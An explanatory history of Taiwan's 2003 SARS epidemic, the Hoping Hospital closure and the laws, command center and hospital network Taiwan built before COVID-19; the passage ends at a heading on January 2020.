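# Taiwan's early response to COVID-19 and the SARS epidemic that prepared it

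## Taiwan and the SARS epidemic of 2003

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the southeast coast of China. By 12 May 2020, more than four months after news of a new virus came out of Wuhan, it had recorded 440 cases of COVID-19 and seven deaths. A common explanation is that Taiwan learned to act early from its 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, 2020), which advises the US Congress, credited "early and aggressive measures" that drew on the experience of SARS. In a column on the anniversary of the epidemic, the Taipei Times called SARS an often-mentioned factor in Taiwan's success.

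SARS can explain Taiwan's early response to COVID-19 only if it exposed faults that Taiwan later fixed, and if those fixes made a difference in 2020. The faults became apparent within a few weeks in the spring of 2003.

### The disease and Taiwan's position

SARS is caused by a coronavirus that was new to humans in 2002. The illness starts with fever, muscle pain and a dry cough, which many milder infections also cause, and it can end in respiratory failure. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the final toll at 8,096 cases and 774 deaths, or about one death for every ten patients, in its *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015), which uses data from December 2003.

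People with SARS do not seem to pass on the virus before they fall ill. The amount of virus in their secretions peaks about ten days after the first symptoms, when many need hospital care. In *SARS in Healthcare Facilities, Toronto and Taiwan*, McDonald, Simor and colleagues (2004) gave this timing as one reason so much of the spread took place among patients, visitors and staff.

The first cases of SARS appeared in Guangdong, a province of southern China, in November 2002. WHO did not receive a report of the illness until three months later, as Braden, Dowell and colleagues (2013) recount in *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*. In February 2003 a doctor from Guangdong spent a night in a Hong Kong hotel, and other people on the same floor carried the virus to Canada, Vietnam and Singapore.

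Taiwan's residents made more than four million trips a year to mainland China, and the great majority of flights home went through Hong Kong, according to Twu, Chen and colleagues (2003) in *Control Measures for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) in Taiwan*. Yet the health authorities in Taiwan and mainland China had no official channel of communication. Chu, Shih and colleagues (2005), in *A Retrospective Review on the 2003 Multinational Outbreaks of SARS*, recall that Taiwan could not get detailed information about the outbreak until Guangdong made it public on 10 February.

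Taiwan also could not turn to WHO as a member. The People's Republic of China claims the island as a province. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, explained during the epidemic that in 1971 Taiwan began to lose its place in the United Nations and most of its agencies, including WHO. At home, Taiwan could rely on National Health Insurance, a single public scheme that covered nearly everyone. The fees the scheme paid hospitals later became part of the argument over what went wrong.

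### Six weeks of apparent control

Taiwan's first SARS patient was a 54-year-old businessman who returned from Guangdong via Hong Kong on 21 February. He fell ill four days later. On 8 March he entered a hospital, where staff cared for him under ordinary precautions. On 14 March doctors found that his wife had pneumonia. The hospital's head of infection control noticed the two cases in one family and ordered the strictest precautions available. The couple's son and a doctor who treated the wife also developed SARS, but that chain of transmission ended with them.

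The health department focused on travellers and the people near them. Hospitals put each of the first 23 patients with probable SARS in a negative-pressure room, which draws air in from the corridor and filters it on the way out to keep the virus from spreading through the building. Taiwan had 764 of these rooms. Most staff wore two layers of protective clothing, and inspectors from Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC) visited all 15 hospitals that had SARS patients. By 14 April, officials had placed 1,572 people in home quarantine. By then, WHO had downgraded Taiwan from an "affected area" to one with limited local transmission, and the government would soon boast of its "three zeros": no deaths, no clusters and no exported cases.

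Twu and colleagues, most of them Taiwanese health officials and doctors, wrote this record so that other countries could learn from it. They traced 19 of the 23 probable cases up to 14 April to travel in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the other four to infection in Taiwan. (They wrongly call all 23 imported in their abstract.) They cautioned that health departments elsewhere had believed their epidemics were under control, only to discover later that the virus had spread undetected. Before the paper came out in June, they added a few lines about a "sobering" new cluster in a Taipei hospital.

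The defence had a gap because doctors recognised SARS largely by asking about travel and contact with a known case, and a patient who could report neither was hard to classify. On 26 March a resident of Amoy Gardens, a Hong Kong housing complex with a large outbreak, flew to Taipei. The next day he took a train to Taichung to see his brother, who became the first person in Taiwan to die of SARS. A 47-year-old woman in another car of the same train also caught the virus. Chen (2008), in *The 2003 SARS Outbreaks in Taiwan*, reconstructed the chain of infection from the genetic sequences of the virus and presents it as the first case of transmission on a train with molecular proof.

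On 6 April the woman went to the emergency room of Hoping (also spelled Heping), a large city-run hospital in Taipei, with a fever and cough. On 9 April she moved to a private hospital, and doctors reported her as a suspected case, although she had had no apparent contact with a SARS patient. *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan* (Hsieh, King and colleagues, 2005) found that the reviewers did not reclassify her as a probable case until 25 April. Hoping had been shut the day before.

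### The sealing of Hoping Hospital

According to Chen, seven Hoping employees developed SARS after the woman's stay. One was a 42-year-old laundry worker. Investigators reconstructed the worker's movements in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003), a field report written before anyone knew how the worker had caught the virus. The worker developed fever and diarrhoea on 12 April and went to the emergency room three times in four days, but stayed on duty, slept in the basement and spent free hours socialising in the emergency room. On 16 April doctors admitted the worker to an ordinary ward with a diagnosis of infectious enteritis, and they did not suspect SARS until 18 April. The investigators estimated that 10,000 patients and visitors and 930 staff might have been exposed by then.

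On 22 April the Department of Health learned of seven cases among the hospital's staff. Officials quarantined 61 other employees linked to them. Within 24 hours ten more cases turned up, none of them among the 61. Contact tracing was already well behind the virus, which had reached the emergency room and six floors.

The authorities closed the building on 24 April. They ordered all staff to return, threatened to punish those who stayed away, and kept more than 1,000 people inside, including patients and their visitors. They planned to quarantine everyone together for two weeks.

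Accounts differ on who was in charge. The US CDC investigators described a task force of the national Department of Health, which met on 23 April. Chen, the Taipei Times and *The SARS Doctors*, a reconstruction by the Taiwanese non-profit news outlet The Reporter, attribute the order to the city government. Party politics deepened the division between the city and national governments, since the mayor, Ma Ying-jeou, belonged to the Kuomintang and the president, Chen Shui-bian, to the rival Democratic Progressive Party. Responsibilities were also split. The city ran the hospital, while a central government committee decided which patients counted as probable SARS cases.

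Nobody had prepared the hospital to be sealed off. Lin Bing-hung, a first-year paediatric resident, e-mailed out a diary describing near "anarchy" in the first days, with few instructions and no proper separation of infected from uninfected people. Staff hung protest banners from the windows. A nurse tried to jump from the eighth floor before colleagues stopped her, and one patient killed himself. When American specialists arrived on 26 April to investigate, the hospital could find only a psychiatrist, Yang Chi-hsien, to guide them into the worst ward. A nurse there told him she was just happy he had come, because no one else had been willing to.

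One surgeon, Chou Ching-kai, refused to go back. He had found recent WHO guidance that recommended ten days of home quarantine for suspected cases, and he stayed home with his family until 1 May, when he complied under threat of arrest. The city dismissed and fined him, and Taiwan's constitutional court later upheld the state's power to quarantine in a ruling on his case.

By 22 May investigators had linked 137 probable cases and 26 deaths to Hoping, and 45 of the cases were health workers. It is impossible to say how many of these people caught the virus because the hospital was sealed. SARS symptoms can take ten days or more to appear, so many of those who fell ill after 24 April must already have been infected. Shih Fu-yuan, an emergency doctor at National Taiwan University Hospital who later studied the episode, told The Reporter that the aim was sound but that many people caught the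 disease because the order concentrated the sick and the healthy in one place.

Events in Beijing lend him some support. According to *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003*, authorities there closed a large hospital one day earlier, moved its SARS patients to designated hospitals, and quarantined the remaining patients, staff and visitors inside for two weeks. Hoping instead kept its SARS patients on two floors and began to transfer them on 29 April.

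### Spread to other hospitals

Hsieh, Chen and Hsu (2004), in *SARS Outbreak, Taiwan, 2003*, attributed several later clusters to people who left Hoping Hospital around the time it closed, some by official transfer and some on their own. The US investigators counted clusters among health workers at eight more hospitals. Many of these clusters seemed to begin with a patient whom nobody yet suspected of having SARS. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2004) reported in *SARS in Hospital Emergency Room* that 31 people caught the virus in the emergency room of National Taiwan University Hospital over three weeks. Four hospitals, including one with 2,300 beds in the south, stopped emergency and routine services.

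Hoping was probably not the source of all the later cases. Chen compared virus samples from different hospitals and found that those from Hoping resembled the Amoy Gardens virus, while samples from at least five other hospitals formed a separate group of unknown origin. If that is right, a second line of infection was spreading through Taiwan unnoticed, and even a perfect quarantine at Hoping would not have stopped it.

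Researchers disagreed about why hospitals did so badly. Hsieh, Chen and Hsu fitted a model to the daily case reports from 5 May to 4 June and estimated that patients waited an average of 12.6 days between admission as suspected cases and reclassification as probable ones. Probable cases had priority for negative-pressure rooms, so they considered the patients still waiting a main source of infection. In *SARS Outbreak in Taiwan* (2004), Hsueh, Yang and colleagues objected that hospitals isolated suspected patients from the first day where rooms were available, and used gowns, gloves and masks where they were not, so the date of reclassification was a poor guide to when a patient was isolated. They blamed weak infection control and poor screening at the door.

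The case reports are not enough to settle the question, because they do not record when each patient was isolated. But in the later study, Hsieh and colleagues described suspected patients who spent days in observation rooms under crude isolation because no proper room was available or no decision had been made.

Lin Bing-hung eventually blamed how Taiwan paid its hospitals. He argued that Hoping had outsourced its laundry because the insurance scheme paid too little, and that it did not warn the laundry workers about linen from possible SARS patients. In the year before SARS, a new hospital chief had also cut staff and tied doctors' pay to the number of services they performed. This could explain why a laundry worker went unprotected, but it explains less well the outbreaks at university and private hospitals under other management. The US investigators pointed to a wider oversight. Families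 in Taiwan often hire attendants to look after relatives in hospital, and infection-control rules written for health workers left these attendants without protective equipment.

Taiwan also had less outside help than its neighbours. Its health authorities said they had asked WHO for support in March and received no response. CMAJ (2019), the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, reported that WHO had passed the request to the US CDC, which sent a team that began work on 16 March. Asked whether political factors explained the lack of direct contact, WHO's David Heymann answered, "Your question is a reply in itself," according to the Jamestown Foundation's *SARS*.

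The Washington Post complained in *Shutting out Taiwan* that WHO had experts in Singapore within days of the outbreak there, but that two experts reached Taipei only after more than six weeks. They came once China gave permission, and by then Taiwan had about 100 probable cases, according to UN News' *WHO team arrives in Taiwan Province*.

Hsieh, Chen and Hsu list the lack of WHO help among the causes of the epidemic. It was hardly the decisive cause at Hoping Hospital, since American specialists had been working in Taiwan for more than a month when the cluster there was discovered. Taiwan's exclusion from WHO did slow the flow of virus samples and information, which researchers complained they were told to request through China. WHO admitted Taiwan as an observer to its annual assembly in 2009, but the invitations stopped in 2017 after relations with Beijing had worsened, and Taiwan was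 again excluded when COVID-19 appeared.

By late May the government had appointed a single commander and set up an emergency operations center, a forerunner of the permanent command center that Taiwan built later. Hospitals checked everyone for fever, and about 100 fever clinics diverted suspected patients from emergency rooms. On 10 May three regional offices of the national insurer took over the review of cases from the overloaded committee in Taipei, and the average wait between diagnosis and classification fell from 8.2 days to 5.7.

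Taiwan isolated its last patient on 15 June. On 5 July WHO took it off the list of places with local transmission, which meant that the last known chain of infection in the world had been broken. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) said that "Taiwan was unlucky" and attributed the epidemic to a lapse at a single hospital. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Chen's second group of viruses, which was found in at least five hospitals and had no known source.

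### Why the counts differ

In the same announcement, WHO reported 674 cases and 84 deaths in Taiwan. Its final table lists 346 cases and 37 deaths. The totals differ because of what counted as a case. During the epidemic, doctors reported a probable case when a patient had SARS symptoms, a possible exposure and signs of pneumonia on an X-ray. From 11 July on, Taiwan discarded 325 of these cases after review. The discarded cases and the final 346 add up to 671, the number of probable cases that American investigators had reported on 9 July.

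| Count | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, July 2003: probable cases as then reported | 674 | 84 |
| WHO, final table: cases that survived the review, and deaths with SARS as the recorded cause | 346 | 37 |
| Hsieh and colleagues: the same cases, with SARS-related deaths added | 346 | 73 |
| Hsieh and colleagues: all confirmed cases by the end of 2004 | 480 | not given |

The review probably excluded some real cases. Laboratory evidence was missing or incomplete for 135 of the excluded patients, 101 of whom had died. Those deaths may help explain higher tolls, such as the 181 deaths that CMAJ quotes from a medical journal. Follow-up tests also identified SARS in 134 people, many with mild symptoms, whom doctors had ruled out or never moved beyond "suspected". Including them brings Hsieh and colleagues' total to 480.

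The share of infections acquired in hospitals also depends on which case count is used. McDonald and colleagues put it at 55 percent of 668 probable cases, and Chu and colleagues at about 80 percent of the final 346.

### What mass quarantine found

From 18 March 2003, Taiwan quarantined close contacts of SARS patients, including relatives, classmates, office neighbours and aircraft passengers seated within three rows. From 28 April, it also quarantined travellers arriving from affected areas. Both groups had to stay in quarantine for 10 to 14 days and take their own temperature two or three times a day. Public health nurses brought meals. Violators could be fined up to about US$8,800 and held in custody for up to two years, while people who completed quarantine received about US$147, according to the US CDC's *Use of Quarantine to Prevent Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*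 (2003). Officials monitored 4,063 of the quarantined contacts at home by video and fined 286 people across both groups for violations.

Quarantine caught very few SARS cases. Hsieh and colleagues counted 151,460 people in quarantine, of whom 24 turned out to have SARS, or about one in 6,300. The other 456 of the 480 confirmed patients, or 95 percent, were not in quarantine when they fell ill. None of the 24 was among the 95,828 quarantined travellers. Of the large groups, family members had the highest rate, with ten cases among 7,921 people, or about one in 800.

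An earlier American count of 133 suspect or probable cases among 131,132 people looks better, but most of these cases were identified by symptoms alone. Laboratories tested throat swabs from 108 of the 133 and found the virus in 21.

Quarantine's one measurable benefit was faster diagnosis. Doctors diagnosed the 24 quarantined patients an average of 1.2 days after their first symptoms, compared with 2.9 days for everyone else. People with SARS become infectious only once they are ill, so earlier diagnosis gave them less time to infect others. The number of infections quarantine prevented is unknown because Taiwan introduced fever checks, masks and new isolation rooms during the same weeks. The traveller quarantine is the hardest part to defend. *Optimizing severe acute respiratory syndrome response strategies* (2007) estimated that quarantining only people with a known exposure could have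 reduced the number confined by about 64 percent, with little loss of effect.

Taiwan CDC mistakenly used the phrase "home isolation" in the mass media when it meant home quarantine. Chen holds that the wording contributed to stigma against people who had only been exposed to the virus.

### A formative near-miss

SARS in Taiwan may count as a formative near-miss, meaning an event harmful enough to change institutions, limited enough to recover from, and similar to a larger threat that comes later. The epidemic closed hospitals and killed people. It was also limited, though not by a wide margin. Heymann said in July 2003 that the last chain of infection had been cut "just in time", with health systems at every major outbreak site strained to the limits of their capacity. COVID-19 is similar to SARS in that it is also a coronavirus disease that spread from China and attacks the lungs. But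 people pass on COVID-19 before they feel ill, which SARS patients apparently did not do, so a defence that relies on fever checks works only partly against it.

SARS was more of a near-miss for the world than for Hoping Hospital. Most countries had few or no imported cases, and the pandemic they feared did not come. A nurse at Hoping recalled that half of the 16 nurses on duty in the laundry worker's ward were infected at one point. The first nurse and the first doctor in Taiwan to die of SARS had both worked there. Any lessons Taiwan's institutions took from 2003 came from a disaster that struck only a few thousand people.

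The definition also depends on hindsight, because an epidemic can meet it only after the larger threat it resembles has arrived. In 2005, when Chu and colleagues drew lessons from SARS, they were worried about a bird flu pandemic.

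## Laws, command center and hospital network built between 2003 and 2019

Taiwan began to rebuild its defences in July 2003, the month WHO took it off the list of places with SARS. Officials feared that the virus would return in winter, when doctors would struggle to tell it from flu. No second epidemic came, but that winter H5N1 bird flu spread through poultry elsewhere in Asia and infected people, and the government kept preparing for a pandemic. The fullest record of this work is Taiwan CDC's *A Decade After SARS* (2013), in which former health ministers and agency heads also describe what they sought but failed to get.

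Taiwan had started some of the work before SARS. An enterovirus epidemic killed 78 children in 1998. The next year the government merged its epidemic-prevention and quarantine offices into Taiwan CDC and gave the old epidemic regulations their current name, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*. From 2001 a national programme paid for hospital isolation rooms and an emergency communications network. SARS sped up the later changes but was not their only cause. Shih Wen-yi, who led the redrafting of the epidemic law as deputy head of Taiwan CDC, recalled that the momentum of the crisis allowed him to finish it in about half a year.

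### What the rewritten law allows

*Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020) describes the Communicable Disease Control Act as the framework for government action in a health emergency. In 2003 the Act was still a 1944 law with a few small amendments. It left so many gaps that the legislature passed a separate SARS statute on 2 May, during the epidemic, and the health department issued 221 orders, notices and legal interpretations between March and August. On 20 January 2004 a single new Act replaced all of these, with 75 articles instead of 46. Lawmakers amended it in 2007 to match WHO's revised International Health Regulations, in 2009 to create a vaccine fund, and again in 2013. The provisions and fines described here come from the current text of the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Communicable Disease Control Act*, which includes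 some changes made since 2020.

Article 3 sorts diseases into five categories by how deadly they are and how fast they spread. SARS is in Category 1 with smallpox and plague, and dengue is in Category 2. Category 5 is for new diseases. The health ministry can add a disease to it by publishing a notice in the government gazette, without a vote in the legislature.

The ministry's predecessor, the Department of Health, already had a similar power in 2003 but was slow to use it. At first it considered listing SARS premature, because nobody yet knew the cause or had a reliable test. It made SARS a notifiable disease on 27 March, 13 days after news broke of the first infected couple. In 2009 it listed the new H1N1 influenza as soon as WHO had published a case definition. SARS seems to have made the department more willing to act on incomplete information, which mattered more here than the wording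 of the law.

Under Article 39, doctors must report a Category 1 or 2 disease within 24 hours, even if they only suspect it. They have a week for Category 3, and the ministry sets the deadline for the other two categories. A doctor who fails to report faces a fine of NT$90,000 to NT$450,000, or roughly US$3,000 to US$15,000. Hotel managers, tour guides, relatives and others must also notify the authorities within 24 hours if they come across a suspected case that no doctor has seen.

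Article 31 requires hospitals to ask patients about their travel and contacts, and requires patients to answer truthfully. This makes it harder for a patient to hide an exposure, but it would not have helped with the woman who brought SARS to Hoping Hospital, because she did not know she had been exposed.

The Act treats patients and contacts separately:

- **Patients.** Anyone with a Category 1 disease must go into isolation at a designated hospital, at the state's expense. If isolation lasts more than 30 days, at least two other specialists must review the need for it, and they must repeat the review every 30 days.
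- **Contacts.** Article 48 allows officials to detain people who have been in contact with a patient and, if necessary, send them to a designated place for examination, vaccination or isolation.
- **Travellers.** Article 58 allows officials to quarantine arrivals from affected areas, either at home or in groups.

A contact who defies an order can be fined NT$60,000 to NT$300,000. A traveller who refuses border quarantine can be fined only NT$10,000 to NT$150,000, although the risk to others may be the same. People who know they have a Category 1 or 5 disease, disobey instructions and infect someone else can go to prison for up to three years.

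Other clauses deal with shortages like the one in 2003, when a lack of masks and protective clothing caused extreme panic among staff at large hospitals. While a CECC exists, the government can requisition private buildings, vehicles, medicines and equipment, take over hospitals and call up medical staff, but it must pay compensation. Article 55 lifts parts of competition and labelling law when the government rations supplies, and waives business tax on goods that companies sell on its behalf at fixed prices. Hoarders who speculate in requisitioned goods face one to seven years in prison.

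### Who commands in an epidemic

Taiwan had no "cross-agency integration mechanism" in 2003, according to the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *SARS experience* (2020), a short public summary. The health department set up its own SARS center on 17 March that year and invited other ministries to meetings. The cabinet did not form a committee with authority over those ministries until 28 April, four days after the closure of Hoping Hospital. *我國生物病原災害應變體系之探討* (蕭, 林 and colleagues, 2016), a review of the emergency system by Taiwan CDC staff, concluded that this late start weakened control of the epidemic and reduced public trust in the government.

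Article 17 of the new Act was the answer. It lets the health ministry set up a CECC if the cabinet agrees. 行政院衛生署's *中央流行疫情指揮中心實施辦法* (2004), the health department's rules for the center, set out the procedure, which a revision in 2008 shortened from 37 articles to 15:

1. The ministry judges how serious an epidemic is, in Taiwan or abroad, and sends the cabinet a specific proposal for mobilisation. It does not have to wait for a case in Taiwan.
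2. The cabinet approves the center, and one person becomes commander.
3. The commander picks one to three deputies, divides the center into sections and appoints their heads.
4. Other ministries send a deputy head or another representative, and station staff at the center on a rota when the commander asks for them.
5. When the danger has passed, the commander asks the cabinet to dissolve the center.

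The commander can give orders to government bodies at every level, state-owned companies, reservist organisations and civic groups, but can only arrange for support from the armed forces. The law does not fix the commander's rank. In 2009 the deputy premier took overall charge and the health minister served under him as commander, while in 2013 the head of Taiwan CDC was commander.

Local governments keep their own powers to close schools, ban gatherings and restrict traffic, but they must use them as the commander instructs. If a local government fails to carry out its duties under the Act, the ministry can step in, immediately in an emergency. Shih described separate central and local chains of command that merge in a crisis. With such a system in April 2003, the city and national governments would have had less room to disagree about who was responsible for Hoping Hospital. A single commander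 could still have sealed the hospital without a plan for separating the sick from the healthy.

Taiwan could also have used its general disaster law, which it had extended to epidemics in May 2003. 蕭 and colleagues preferred the Communicable Disease Control Act because it deals specifically with infectious disease. The disaster law covers many kinds of emergency but focuses on natural disasters and has no special provisions for epidemics.

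### The National Health Command Center

The CECC, which exists only during an epidemic, meets in a permanent facility, the NHCC. In 2003 the SARS commander, Lee Ming-liang, worked from a temporary center in the basement of Taiwan CDC. That November the health minister, Chen Chien-jen, visited the command center of the US health department, where staff collected and analysed information continuously and could switch to managing an emergency. He decided that Taiwan should copy it. The government established the NHCC on paper on 10 May 2004, formed a working group on 16 August, and opened the center on the seventh floor of Taiwan CDC on 18 January 2005.

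Taiwan CDC's *NHCC* describes a command center with space for about 100 people, video links to regional offices and hospitals, and satellite phones in case ordinary lines fail. The center can handle epidemics, bioterrorism and mass-casualty emergencies. Its screens combine data from National Health Insurance, disease reports and medical stockpiles. Staff in a separate room follow news about infectious diseases. In 2007, Taiwan CDC wrote a program that searched Google News for signs of outbreaks abroad, so that staff could spend less time searching by hand.

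The NHCC also became the contact point for two channels that Taiwan had lacked during SARS. In January 2009 WHO agreed to include Taiwan in the information exchange under the International Health Regulations, though not as a member. At the end of 2010 Taiwan and mainland China signed an agreement on medical cooperation, which let Taiwanese officials ask their mainland counterparts directly about an outbreak. Both channels depended on the other side's willingness to answer.

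### Compulsory quarantine before the constitutional court

The surgeon who refused to return to Hoping Hospital in 2003 took his case to Taiwan's constitutional court. A background note to the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 690* (2011) lists his penalties as a demerit, a fine and a three-month suspension, but not the dismissal that other accounts report. The law in force in 2003 did not mention quarantine by name, but it let officials detain contacts of patients, send them to designated places for examination, and take "other necessary measures". The surgeon argued that that phrase was too vague, that confinement was disproportionate, and that he had been denied due process.

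The court ruled against him on 30 September 2011. It accepted that compulsory quarantine deprives people of their liberty, but distinguished it from punishment because its purpose is to protect life and health. The judges gave three main reasons:

- **Vagueness.** People could work out from the purpose of the law that "necessary measures" might include quarantine. The court applied a more lenient test here than it would for a criminal penalty.
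- **Proportionality.** Under a stricter test, the court found quarantine necessary and effective against a new and deadly disease, with no less restrictive alternative.
- **Due process.** Health officials could order quarantine without a judge, because they had the expertise and could act faster. People who objected could still challenge the order afterwards.

The second reason is the most open to doubt. Taiwan quarantined tens of thousands of other contacts at home during the same epidemic, which is what the surgeon had wanted. Four justices raised concerns about due process in dissenting opinions. One of them, Hsu Tzong-li, criticised the majority for letting officials take away people's freedom without judicial scrutiny.

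The court also asked for the law to include a maximum length for quarantine, clear rules on who carries it out and how, prompt remedies for people who dispute it, and compensation. The present Act meets these requests only in part. It provides for compensation for losses from isolation or quarantine while a CECC exists, but Article 48 still sets no maximum period for contacts and no procedure for going to court. The 30-day review applies to patients in isolation. Shin-Rou Lin, a legal scholar who compared Taiwan's handling of tuberculosis, measles, SARS and COVID-19, found the Act's contents fragmented. When 2020 began, compulsory quarantine had the court's approval, but Taiwan had not adopted all the safeguards the court had requested.

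### A network of hospitals for infectious patients

People caught SARS mainly in hospitals, and patients kept moving between them. *Taiwan's Experience in Hospital Preparedness and Response for Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Kao, Ko and colleagues, 2017) describes a disorganised referral system that may have spread the virus further. Some hospitals turned away people with suspicious symptoms. Many people stopped seeking care, and outpatient visits fell by 14 percent overall and by 30 percent at public hospitals.

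The government began building the Communicable Disease Control Medical Network in July 2003 to decide in advance where infectious patients would go. The network divides Taiwan into six regions, each with a commander and a deputy who can move patients, staff and equipment between hospitals. Designated hospitals must accept infectious patients. Supporting hospitals, usually large medical centers, provide specialists and extra staff. Taipei's designated hospital is Hoping, and its supporting hospital is National Taiwan University Hospital.

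A designated hospital opens in stages, first using its isolation wards, then clearing a floor, then a building, and finally the whole hospital, moving other patients elsewhere as it goes. This addresses the worst feature of the Hoping closure, the lack of any plan for moving patients out. Each region also keeps a list of additional health workers, equal in number to 30 percent of the staff at its designated hospitals, who must attend training and yearly drills.

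The network went through several versions:

| Period | Designated hospitals | Supporting hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003 to March 2004 | 22, in three categories based on disease and capacity | none |
| April to December 2004 | 24, graded as national, regional or local | none |
| 2005 to 2008 | 25, with the same grades | 19 |
| 2008 to 2012 | 25, without grades | 19 |
| 2013 | 22 | 17 |
| From 2014 | 6, one for each region | 6 |

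Taiwan CDC dropped the grades because opening a hospital near the outbreak was quicker than working through a hierarchy. After the cut to six, local governments could still designate hospitals of their own, and by 2017 they had 21.

The government also began to check infection control more often. Before SARS it had relied mainly on hospital accreditation visits every three or four years. In September and October 2003 inspectors visited 186 hospitals, and the 2004 Act gave such inspections a legal basis. A hospital that ignores infection control rules now risks a fine or suspension of its services.

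### Stockpiles, the 1922 hotline and airport checks

Article 20 of the Act requires the authorities and hospitals to keep enough medicines, equipment and protective gear in stock. At the end of 2003, Taiwan CDC introduced a computer system that tracks deliveries, use and remaining supplies. The agency also set minimum stocks and held drills in moving supplies to where they were needed.

During SARS, Taiwan CDC received more calls than its lines and staff could handle, and answering them kept the agency from its other work. The government opened an easy-to-remember number, 1922, on 26 May 2003. In February 2004, Taiwan CDC hired a telecom company to run a call center. The contract required the company to add staff within two working days of a rise in the alert level and to move to round-the-clock service at the higher levels.

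Demand for the hotline was modest in quiet times. 陳 and 王 (2005), in *「民眾疫情通報及諮詢服務中心」執行成效報告*, counted 88,564 calls over about 18 months, or 164 a day, most of which a recorded message could handle. Staff logged 8,648 calls, 87 percent of them as "other", which included hang-ups and nuisance calls. The public reported 131 suspected outbreaks or cases, of which ten were confirmed as diseases such as tuberculosis and dengue. The line gave Taiwan a well-known number and a service that could expand in an emergency, and finding cases was not its main purpose.

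Taiwan kept the infrared cameras that it had used to check for fever at airports during SARS. In December 2004 it dropped the health form for all arrivals because officials had found too few cases with it. The cameras and symptom checks also found few cases. Among about 120 million arrivals from 2004 to 2012, officials recorded symptoms in 170,765 and found a notifiable disease in 1,078, or about one arrival in 110,000. These figures do not show how many infected travellers got through. Chang Feng-yee, then head of Taiwan CDC, wrote in 2013 that border controls could not keep out every case, partly because of incubation periods, and that Taiwan also needed surveillance in communities, hospitals and schools.

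Taiwan CDC needed more doctors to run this system. Su Ih-jen, who took over the agency during SARS, recalled that only seven of its more than 800 staff were doctors, which made it hard to deal with hospitals. The legislature approved 30 posts for medical officers.

### Alarms between 2004 and 2019

Taiwan raised its SARS alert on 24 April 2004, two days after China announced new cases in Beijing. Later in the decade the health minister Hou Sheng-mou set up what he called the first central epidemic command center, to fight dengue in the south. Its main task was getting the health and environment agencies to work together against mosquitoes. Starting in August 2005, President Chen Shui-bian also chaired three national security meetings on bird flu.

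The 2009 influenza pandemic was a much larger test. Early on 22 April, Taipei time, the US CDC announced that two children in California had caught a new flu virus. Taiwan CDC discussed the news at its meeting that morning. It raised its travel warning for the United States and Mexico on 26 April and activated its pandemic plan. Twenty-six ministries and agencies took part in the CECC's first meeting on 28 April. Taiwan did not confirm its first case until 20 May.

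Taiwan tried at first to contain the virus. It put the disease in Category 1, and in late May the CECC told four designated hospitals to each clear a building for confirmed patients. After WHO judged the pandemic moderate, Taiwan removed the disease from Category 1 on 19 June, which ended compulsory isolation. From August at least 1,500 clinics and hospitals offered the antiviral drug Tamiflu through National Health Insurance, and in November children began to receive vaccines at school. The CECC closed on 24 February 2010.

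Taiwan recorded 1.8 deaths per million people. Only two members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a lower rate, and the US rate was about five times as high. Kao and colleagues take this comparison as evidence that the hospital network worked well. The low death rate is better evidence that ministries and hospitals could work together than that Taiwan could stop a virus, since the government gave up on containment after less than two months. Antivirals and vaccines, which did not exist for a new coronavirus, may also explain part of the result.

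Some problems from 2003 came back in a milder form. Several agencies had to deal with panic buying of masks. A vaccine made in Taiwan also set off a bitter political fight. Yang Chih-liang, then the health minister, complained that he spent much of the pandemic answering legislators and the media. He also took legal action over reports of deaths from the vaccine. These disputes led to the 2013 amendment of the Act, which strengthened the government's power to demand corrections of false reports about an epidemic.

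On 3 April 2013 Taiwan activated a CECC again, after people in mainland China died of H7N9 bird flu. Twenty-three ministries and agencies took part, and inspectors enforced a ban on selling and slaughtering live poultry in traditional markets. The center closed on 11 April 2014. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which began around that time, Taiwan used the hospital network to prepare and had six suspected cases, none confirmed. Taiwan had also developed a test for the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) within two weeks of the first international reports in 2012.

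These alarms gave officials regular practice in responding early and working across ministries, but none required them to trace and isolate every case of a deadly virus that was spreading from person to person in Taiwan.

### Signs of decay before 2020

Outside reviewers mostly praised the system, though people inside it were more worried. The health department commissioned an American biosecurity center to review it in 2012, and the center found the preparations well developed and encouraged Taiwan to keep improving them. Foreign experts also judged Taiwan's main airport and the port of Kaohsiung well above WHO's minimum standard.

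Lack of money was the most common complaint. Chen Chien-jen and Yang Chih-liang both wanted a permanent epidemic fund. Yang proposed adding NT$1 billion a year until the fund reached NT$10 billion, but the government said it could not afford this. "Many people think budgets should be cut when there is no infectious disease," Yang wrote, and called this a mistake. Taiwan CDC reported in 2013 that yearly budget cuts could hold back its surveillance systems and that it was hard to keep experienced staff. In 2016, 蕭 and colleagues warned that Taiwan could run short of epidemic specialists without regular training.

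The hospital network also shrank, from 771 available negative-pressure rooms in its early years to 428 in 2012. Isolation wards were expensive to maintain and usually stood empty, so some hospitals became less willing to take part. Kao and colleagues, who worked for Taiwan CDC, present the later cut to six regional hospitals as a way to concentrate resources, but acknowledge that it followed budget cuts. By then, much of the equipment was 14 years old, and nobody had reviewed the rules on compensating requisitioned health workers since SARS.

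Unannounced inspections during the Ebola epidemic found that staff wore full protective equipment, moved patients quickly and reported cases on time. But patients waited too long for an isolation ward, and emergency departments still needed to get better at asking about travel, occupation, contacts and clusters of illness.

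## The three weeks from the first online report to the first case

Taiwan's rebuilt system first faced a new coronavirus on 31 December 2019. On 30 December, the health commission of Wuhan, a city of 11 million in central China, had sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia cases with no known cause. Internet users leaked them within minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology written for the US Congress. The same day, doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital shared a photograph of a patient's laboratory report with a positive SARS result circled in red. One of them, the eye doctor Li Wenliang, told former classmates in a private chat that there were seven SARS cases linked to a seafood market.

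### How the news reached Taiwan CDC

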